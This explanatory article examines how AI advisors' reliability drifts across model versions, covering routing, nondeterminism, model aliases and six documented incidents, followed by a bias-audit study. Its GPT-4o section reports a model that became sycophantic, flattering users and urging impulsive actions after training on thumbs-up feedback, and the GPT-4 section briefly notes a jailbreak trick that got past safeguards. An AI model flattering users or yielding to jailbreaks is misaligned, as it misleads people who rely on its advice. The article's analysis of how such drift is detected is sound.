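# Detecting Reliability Drift in AI Advisors Across Model Versions and Updates

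## What does it mean for an AI advisor's reliability to drift?

An AI advisor is an AI model, together with the product around it, that people consult for judgments they then act on. For example, a pharmacist may ask one whether two drugs interact, or an investment fund may ask which start-ups deserve a meeting. Over weeks of use, users form a view of when they can depend on the advisor and when they should check its answers. Reliability drift is a change over time in how often, or on which questions, they can trust its judgment. It matters because the companies that run these models keep changing them, sometimes without an announcement, while the interface stays the same.

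Nearly all such advisors run on large language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Customers reach them through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets one piece of software query another. Either way, the model usually runs on someone else's servers, so the person who relies on the advisor does not control it and sees little beyond its answers.

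### From question to answer

A question passes through several layers before an answer returns, and a provider can change any one of them while leaving the rest alone.

Many products choose a model before answering a request. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a router in a programming assistant that picks among OpenAI and Anthropic models based on the request's complexity and which models are available. GitHub warns that the set of models will change over time. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that can switch ChatGPT to another model mid-conversation when the topic turns sensitive or emotional. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch is temporary and works message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Consecutive replies in one chat can therefore come from different models. Similarly, in Anthropic's programming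 tool, Claude Code, another model takes over when automatic safety filters flag a request to one of the company's Fable models, most often in cybersecurity or biology.

The product then assembles the text that the model will receive. It adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or deployer and comes before the user's message, and it may also add notes from earlier conversations, retrieved documents and a list of tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, points out that the model may receive a different input even when a user repeats a question word for word, because the memory or the documents have changed. An answer can therefore be wrong even when the model has not become worse. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives the example of a question about a supplier's return policy,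 where a fluent answer may rest on an outdated document.

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI set the default to medium when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A customer who has never changed the setting gets whatever default the provider picks.

The product layer is everything around the model that shapes its answers: the system prompt, default settings, tools, memory and routing. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A provider can change the weights too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists further training, distillation into another model, and quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save money. It also lists causes in the hardware and software that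 run the model, such as a different graphics chip, a different compiler, or an error that sends requests to a misconfigured server.

### The same question, two answers

Even when nobody has changed anything, the answer may differ from one attempt to the next. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

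The software then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors the top score. Suppose a loan recommendation depends on whether the next word is "approve" or "decline", and "approve" scores higher by 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "approve" about 55% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, it does so about 73% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. So at ordinary settings, the model's answer to a borderline case varies from day to day without any drift. Some providers don't let users set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom value.

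Answers still vary in practice when the temperature is set to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Other customers' traffic therefore alters the last digits of the scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account and adds that the chosen token flips when the top two scores are nearly equal.

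Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model returned 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the faster of their two versions.

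Queens is in New York City, so the variation misled nobody who asked about Feynman. It is more harmful in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in the early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, which affects accuracy. Changing the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip had these effects. A provider that moves a model to new hardware may therefore change some of its answers unintentionally.

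### Names that stay and names that move

Customers identify a model by either a snapshot name or an alias. A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider offers as fixed. The provider can point an alias at a newer version without changing the name.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version, because the company stopped putting dates in its names between the two. Google sorts its names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It changes the model behind gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email, and promises only that the models behind its stable names "usually don't change". OpenAI regularly updates what it calls a "chat-latest snapshot",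 which in the terms used here is an alias. It re-pointed that alias in June, August and October 2026. Because the alias follows the latest model in ChatGPT, paying subscribers to the app are in effect using a moving name too, whether they know it or not.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long audits of AI models stay valid, separates two kinds of drift that follow from the distinction between names. Version drift occurs when the name still refers to the same model, but its answers change because the provider has changed how it serves the model. Product drift occurs when answers change because the provider has replaced, redirected or retired the model behind the name.

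A snapshot protects its user from most product drift but not from version drift. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name constant but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It tells customers who notice odd behavior in a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they took in images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The fix was welcome, but earlier test results on charts or scans no longer described the models.

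The protection against product drift is also incomplete. Facchini documents that Google began redirecting requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on October 8, 2026. The older name has the form of a stable one, but it became an alias after customers had built on it. Facchini also found that the two kinds of drift are documented differently. Providers generally give dates for replacements and retirements, but changes in how a model is served often have no date, so a user who suspects one has nothing to check the suspicion against.

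### Changed, different, worse

People who complain that an advisor "has changed" may mean that the model changed, that its answers changed, or that its judgment got worse. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

A model or its surroundings can change without visibly affecting what it recommends. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged; a user might have noticed only the speed. Answers can also change while the model stays the same, as the 80 biographies of Feynman show. A change in an answer may also be a correction. Establishing that judgment has become worse requires comparing the answers with a standard of what is right. For many questions people ask an advisor, that standard takes time to become available or is open to dispute.

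The score on a test can hide the damage. Suppose someone puts the same 100 questions to the old and the new version of an advisor, and both get 90 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The eight answers in the top row that went from right to wrong are negative flips. Eight others went from wrong to right, so the score did not change. But 8 of the 90 answers that a user had learned to trust are now wrong.

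How much this hurts depends on what the user had learned. Suppose all ten old errors concerned pensions, and she knew this and checked every pension answer herself. Under the old version she acted on no wrong answers. Under the new one she acts on eight, all in areas she stopped checking long ago, while she still checks pension answers that are now mostly right. She would act on the same eight mistakes even if the new version had corrected all ten old errors and raised its score to 92. Abbas and colleagues say more generally that successive releases can drift in behavior even as their aggregate capability improves, but they cite earlier research for this and did not measure it themselves.

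The new score equals the old score, minus the negative flips, plus the flips in the other direction. If both versions score 90 out of 100, there could have been anywhere from zero to ten negative flips.

Some errors also cost more than others. Abbas and colleagues propose multiplying the probability of each type of failure by the loss it causes, then adding up the results. If the ten old errors cost $10 each, the old version loses $100 over the 100 questions. If the eight new errors cost $1,000 each and the two remaining old ones still cost $10 each, the new version loses $8,020 with the same score. Abbas and colleagues exclude harms too grave to price, such as a severe clinical error, from the sum and treat them as hard limits.

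Some or all of the flips in the table could be due to chance, however. Suppose an advisor has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on any given attempt, and someone asks it the same 100 questions twice. On average, 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 answers will go from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right, even though the model hasn't changed. Real models answer most questions the same way nearly every time and vary on a few, so chance should usually produce fewer flips than that. Still, eight flips from a single run of each version do not prove that anything has drifted. The table shows drift only if the new version keeps getting those eight questions wrong when asked again.

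### Which parts of judgment can shift

Accuracy is the easiest part to describe, and an advisor can keep all of it and still become a worse one.

An advisor's stated confidence can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 answers right. It marks 80 answers as certain, of which 79 are right, and 20 as doubtful, of which 11 are right. The new version also gets 90 right but presents every answer as certain. A user who checks only the doubtful answers would miss one error with the old version and ten with the new one.

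Deference is how readily an advisor adjusts its answers to match what the user seems to believe. A manager who writes "this contract looks fine to me, doesn't it?" may get a different assessment from one who asks what is wrong with it. An update may make an advisor more or less deferential without changing its answers to neutral questions, so a test containing only neutral questions would miss the shift.

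Whether an advisor answers a question often depends on the product layer. Facchini records that Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on July 1, 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Refusals also distort measures of accuracy. An advisor that answers 80 out of 100 questions and gets 76 right is correct 95% of the time when it answers, but the user still has no correct answer to 24 of the questions.

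Drift in values and political leaning is the hardest to measure, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare against. An advisor that summarizes a dispute over taxation may begin to give one side's arguments more space while every sentence remains true. But one can measure a preference and whether it changes. Facchini did this by asking models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The models preferred graduates of elite universities, though Facchini did not claim that this was unfair. If a fund used such a model to screen applicants, its choices could start to favor some applicants over others without any single recommendation looking like a mistake.

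## What happened in the documented cases, and who noticed first?

Six incidents between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct what changed, what the provider's own tests showed and who noticed. Customers received a different version of the model in the first three, while in the other three the model stayed the same and something around it changed.

### GPT-4, March to June 2023

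By the early summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had become worse. OpenAI denied making it worse. The company offered March and June snapshots of the model through its API, so outsiders could put the same questions to both. In July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published such a comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

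The figures seemed to confirm what users suspected, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100% and always answering "no" would have scored zero. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, while the June version almost always called it composite. In most cases neither version did the arithmetic. The March version would list the divisors it needed to check, then answer without checking them.

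Narayanan and Kapoor explained the result by separating capability from behavior. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which they say providers never repeat. Fine-tuning is a later, cheaper round of training that providers redo regularly, and it affects which capabilities appear in response to a given prompt. In their view, the study showed changed behavior but no evidence of lost capability.

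Chen and colleagues revised the study in October 2023, doubling the number of tasks to eight and adding 500 composite numbers to the prime test. On all 1,000 numbers, the March version scored 84.0% and the June version 51.1%. The June score supports the critics, because a model that gives the same answer every time would score 50%. The March score fits their account less well, because to get 840 numbers right, that version must have recognized at least 340 of the 500 composites, even if it made no mistakes on the primes. The disagreement may come from the choice of numbers, since Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3.

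The prompt told the model to think step by step, and the June version had largely stopped doing so. In the July data, its answers averaged about four characters, the length of "[No]", compared with 821 for the March version. The revised study also asked the models to count the "happy" numbers in a range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when the squares of their digits are repeatedly summed. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. The June version was therefore no worse at the task when asked plainly, but the instruction now barely helped. Chen and colleagues concluded that weaker instruction-following was a primary factor in GPT-4's drift, which is close to what their critics had argued.

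They also changed the code test. In July they had reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs from running. When they removed the marks, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions. The code had improved, but a company that fed the newer version's output straight into other software would have found most of its programs failing.

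Two of the added tasks are closer to what people ask of an advisor. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions were negative flips, going from right to wrong. Some of these flips may be due to chance, for the reasons given in the previous section. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, the share GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and it often replied that it had no personal opinions.

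GPT-3.5 kept answering the opinion questions, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. To see how much of this was noise, Chen and colleagues did a null test by running each version twice and comparing the answers. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so randomness explains only a small part of the 27%.

Some results improved. When harmful requests came with a well-known trick for bypassing its safeguards, GPT-4 answered 78% of them directly in March and 31% in June. The study documents a large change in behavior and a modest loss on one professional exam, but no general decline in ability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought the distinction between behavior and ability would be little comfort to users, whose carefully developed prompts might stop working. The distinction also does little to settle whether the original complaints were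 right. Those complaints had been building for a couple of months before the study came out, and some may have predated the June version.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

People at OpenAI sensed a problem with an update to GPT-4o before its release. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in a year under the same name. The update that began rolling out on April 24 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

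During the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favor a response because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

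Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The same was true of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

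The favorable A/B result was weak evidence that the update gave better advice. OpenAI judges such tests partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get thumbs-up clicks, so users were likely to favor the update either way.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because the automated tests and A/B results were favorable, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought that overruling the testers was the biggest mistake. That is easier to see in hindsight. To know how much weight such impressions deserve, one would also need to know how often testers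 felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend after the launch. By Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure reached many of them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who felt that their advisor had become too agreeable could not connect that feeling to an announced change.

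OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioral problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to sometimes let volunteers try an update first, and to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. When using feedback from users in training, it would give more weight to their long-term satisfaction.

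### Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the previous version's name, which ended in 03-25 for March 25, to the new model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), a post by Google product manager Logan Kilpatrick, presented the new version as better at coding and mentioned the redirect near the end. Customers didn't have to do anything to get the improved model, but those who had chosen the dated name to keep the March model lost it without warning.

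Kilpatrick's evidence of improvement came mostly from programming. The new version ranked first on a leaderboard where people vote on web apps built by AI, and two coding companies praised it. Customers with other uses reported problems in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread that a developer posting as H_Express opened on Google's forum. One said requests that used to take 20 seconds now took over five minutes. Another's application stopped working on the day of the switch because the new version hit its limit on output length, apparently by spending more tokens on reasoning. A third reported that many of the company's internal evaluations now failed consistently. Several missed the old version's willingness to tell them they were wrong.

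Most people who post in such a thread have a complaint, so it cannot show how common these problems were. But the replacement was easy to verify. One developer posted the data returned with an answer, and it named the May model even though the application had requested the March one.

H_Express and others then found that Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, still offered the original model. They sent requests with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. They compared the texts, token counts and log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens). On Vertex AI, requests to the March and May names returned completely different results, while requests to two names for the March model returned identical ones. The identical results rule out ordinary variation between requests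 as the explanation for the difference between March and May.

The developers disagreed about whether Google had broken a promise. H_Express accepted that Google's documentation reserved the right to change preview models without notice but argued that a date in a name implies a fixed version. Others replied that "preview" was warning enough. According to H_Express, the switch also prevented the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, from rerunning a test to correct a mistake they had found in their published cost figures for the March model. The thread's title was later updated to note that Google had formally responded after eight days. In June, Google released another version and said it addressed feedback on the style and structure of the previous version's responses.

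### Grok, May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorization. According to xAI's statement in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, and that xAI had also blamed a February incident on an unauthorized change.

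Somebody bypassed the review process that should have stopped the edit. Anyone on X could read the resulting replies, and xAI published its explanation within about two days. A similar edit to a private advisor might have lasted longer, particularly if it changed answers on a topic that few customers asked about.

xAI promised three things, according to IT-Online. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team working around the clock. The first promise soon proved unreliable. In July 2025, xAI blamed another incident, in which Grok posted antisemitic remarks, partly on a sentence in the system prompt. Willison found that the sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. He attributed the gap to xAI's practice of updating the public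 copy by hand. A published prompt helps an outsider detect drift only if it matches the one in use.

### Claude, August and September 2025

In late summer 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first fault began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to process up to a million tokens at once. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of Claude Code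 users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The second fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third fault was in how the software picks the next token. The software discards the least likely tokens before drawing one at random, and to save time it used an approximate method to find the most likely ones. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but with certain batch sizes it sometimes dropped the most likely one. A December 2024 patch had accidentally masked this fault until late August, when Anthropic's engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the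 underlying problem. The fault then came and went depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from its usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. Even then it was slow to connect the surge of complaints on August 29 with a traffic change that day, which had looked routine. Its first public notice, reproduced by Willison (2025), mentioned only a 56.5-hour problem with Opus 4.1 and a related one with Opus 4. According to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic disclosed on September 9 that Sonnet 4 had been affected since August 5.

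The company's evaluations had not picked up the decline. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault in the middle of an answer may not affect the final score, which is a problem for any test of an advisor. It also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The effect on average scores would also have been small at first. If, for example, a misdirected request was 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the average score would have fallen by 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests were affected and by 3.2 points when 16% were, while a user whose requests kept going to the wrong server would have experienced the full 20-point drop.

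Privacy rules slowed the search further. Anthropic's engineers generally could not look at conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback, so they lacked examples of what had gone wrong. Specific reports from users helped them isolate the faults.

Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault on September 4 and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Google's Vertex AI on September 16. The rollout on Amazon's cloud service was still under way when the postmortem appeared. Anthropic had reversed the change behind the stray characters on September 2. It withdrew the faulty token selection from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12, and it switched to an exact method that is slightly less efficient. The company also promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers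 use. It stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The faults it described are consistent with that claim, but outsiders cannot verify it.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Half a year later Anthropic faced a similar wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes, all in the product layer. The model's weights had not changed and the API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the same model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

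On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes worked on a problem for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results on most tasks, and the company accepted the decline in exchange for speed. It explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, yet most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it easier to see. The company restored the higher default on April 7.

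The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can check why it made a particular edit. To make idle sessions quicker and cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. The bug made the program keep deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working, but with less and less information about why it had made its earlier decisions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

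This bug had passed human and automated reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff. It appeared only after an idle period, and two unrelated experiments hid it when Anthropic's engineers first tried to reproduce it. The engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code, along with the related code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

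Anthropic made the third change on April 16, the day it released Opus 4.7. It added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the system prompt at a time to measure each line's effect. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. The instruction cannot explain the March complaints, and users would have had difficulty separating its effect from that of the new model released the same day.

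Some users had collected their own evidence. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a report published on GitHub, analyzed 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. Claude Code read an average of 6.6 files per edit until February 12, but only 2.0 in the weeks after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. LeadDev attributed a widely circulated analysis with the same totals to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering.

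These counts are more informative than an impression that the tool "feels worse" because they describe what it did. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because all the files came from one group of projects and the user had begun running many more sessions at once in early March, so the work had changed along with the tool. The report, which Claude itself wrote from the user's data, linked the decline to a change, rolled out in early March, that hid the model's reasoning from view. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only what users saw, not how much the model reasoned, though he accepted that other changes could have had an effect.

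Anthropic's three changes also don't fully explain the timing of the decline. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 between February 13 and March 7, a period that mostly preceded the first change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* noted that the postmortem does not verify everything in the report, although the symptoms match closely.

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the program reproduced the problems. Many employees were using different builds from the one customers had. The three changes also reached different users at different times, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several canceled their subscriptions. One user quoted by InfoQ said that people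 notice a drop in quality when they work with the tool directly, but that in an automated process it may stay hidden until several tasks later.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised a longer trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less capable. These measures fill a gap left by its September 2025 promises, which focused on server faults. They address the first of the three changes less well, because Anthropic's tests had given the right warning in that case.

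### The cases compared

The table lists each Claude and Claude Code fault separately. Where the detection date is uncertain, it gives the time until the provider reversed the change. The last column names a test that, in hindsight, would probably have exposed the problem.

| Case | Cause | Days to detection | First to notice | Test that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | New version often ignored the instruction to reason step by step | About 30, until the first published comparison | Users suspected a decline; outside researchers measured a change | The same prompts on both snapshots, with a balanced mix of correct answers |
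| GPT-4o, 2025 | New reward signal, combined with other changes, favored agreement | 3 from the start of the rollout | OpenAI's testers, before launch | Questions in which the user states a mistaken or harmful view |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Google pointed a dated name at a newer model | Less than 1 | Developers; Google's announcement also mentioned it | A check of the model name returned with each answer |
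| Grok, 2025 | Unauthorized edit to the system prompt | At most 2 | People reading its replies on X | Automatic comparison of the live prompt with the approved one |
| Claude, 2025: routing | Requests went to the wrong servers | About 3 weeks until an investigation; 30 until the fix began to roll out | Users | Continuous tests on live servers, scored separately for each type of server |
| Claude, 2025: stray characters | Faulty server configuration | At most 8 | Users reported worse answers; Anthropic traced the cause | An automatic search for characters from the wrong language |
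| Claude, 2025: token selection | Approximate method dropped the likeliest token | About 9 for Haiku 3.5; 17 for Opus 3 | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; users for Opus 3 | Comparison with an exact method at many batch sizes |
| Claude Code, 2026: effort | Lower default setting | Known before launch; reversed after 34 | Anthropic's tests, then users | Anthropic's existing tests, with a limit on the acceptable loss |
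| Claude Code, 2026: lost reasoning | Bug deleted earlier reasoning at every turn | At most 15 | Users | A long task resumed after an hour's pause, on the public version |
| Claude Code, 2026: length limit | New line in the system prompt | At most 4 | Anthropic, while investigating other complaints | The broader evaluations, run with and without the new line |

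## How long does an assessment of a model stay true?

In most of the cases above, people complained first and measured afterwards. A few researchers have instead tested an advisor, waited weeks or months, and tested it again. Their findings matter to anyone who relies on a single assessment of a model. New York City, for instance, accepts a bias audit of an AI hiring tool for up to a year.

### One pitch, many founders

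Facchini's start-up study followed its models for 13 months. Each request asked a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and consider a founder who had built an AI tool for learning languages. The founder had a working prototype and some early users, and was raising seed money. The model had to say whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros.

Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The 36 names suggested a man or a woman of White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma origin. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and a less prestigious one in each of the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 requests per run. Facchini did the runs on September 14, 2025, September 14, 2026, and October 18 and 19, 2026, for a total of 248,400 requests.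 The prompts in the first two rounds are identical byte for byte, so differences in wording cannot explain any change in the answers between them.

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs that used this pitch. In October 2026, Facchini also tried pitches for five other businesses, from delivery-routing software to second-hand children's clothing. Across the six models tested that month and all six pitches, the premium was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini suggests that models share the preference because they learn from similar records of past investing, but did not test this explanation.

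The models themselves were less durable. The 2025 round covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. By the following September, Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash and Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411. Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Requests still worked only for OpenAI's dated snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027.

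### The model that kept its name

To compare runs, Facchini expressed each preference as an effect size called Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{elite}} - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the average investments in the two groups, and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. In September 2025, gpt-4.1 gave elite founders an average of 16,950 euros more, for a *d* of 0.47. A year later the difference was 12,966 euros and *d* was 0.37, about four fifths of its original size. Almost all of the decline came from the American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while Oxford's over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed.

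Some of the other preferences changed more. In 2025, founders with French names received more than those with White American names (*d* = 0.30), but a year later this advantage was gone. The penalty for having studied in China rather than the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

The certainty of these changes depends on what counts as an observation. If each of the 5,400 requests counts separately, the declines in the elite and French premiums are too large to be chance. But the requests used only 36 names, and a few unusual names could distort the result. Facchini therefore ran a stricter test that treats the names as a sample and corrects for examining nine preferences. On this test, no single change is statistically significant, including the fall in the elite premium. The nine changes taken together are significant (p = 0.005), meaning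 that differences this large would turn up about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. The 2025 audit as a whole therefore no longer described the model, although nobody can say with confidence which of its findings had changed.

A fund that had noted only the rougher finding, that the model moderately favored elite graduates, would still have been right, because Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite premium.

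The cause of the change is unknown. In 2025, Facchini did not record which model name the server returned with each answer, and the outputs alone cannot show whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or had replaced it. Facchini claims only that requests to this name produced different results than before.

The October round shows how much a model can change in five weeks. Facchini could compare five models whose names had stayed the same, and three of them, including gpt-4.1, showed no change that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did change, with its elite premium rising from 0.71 to 0.88 and the share of its answers that offered exactly 420,000 euros rising from 4.7% to 28.2%. The premium of gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single September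 run, so Facchini interprets the drop as instability rather than drift.

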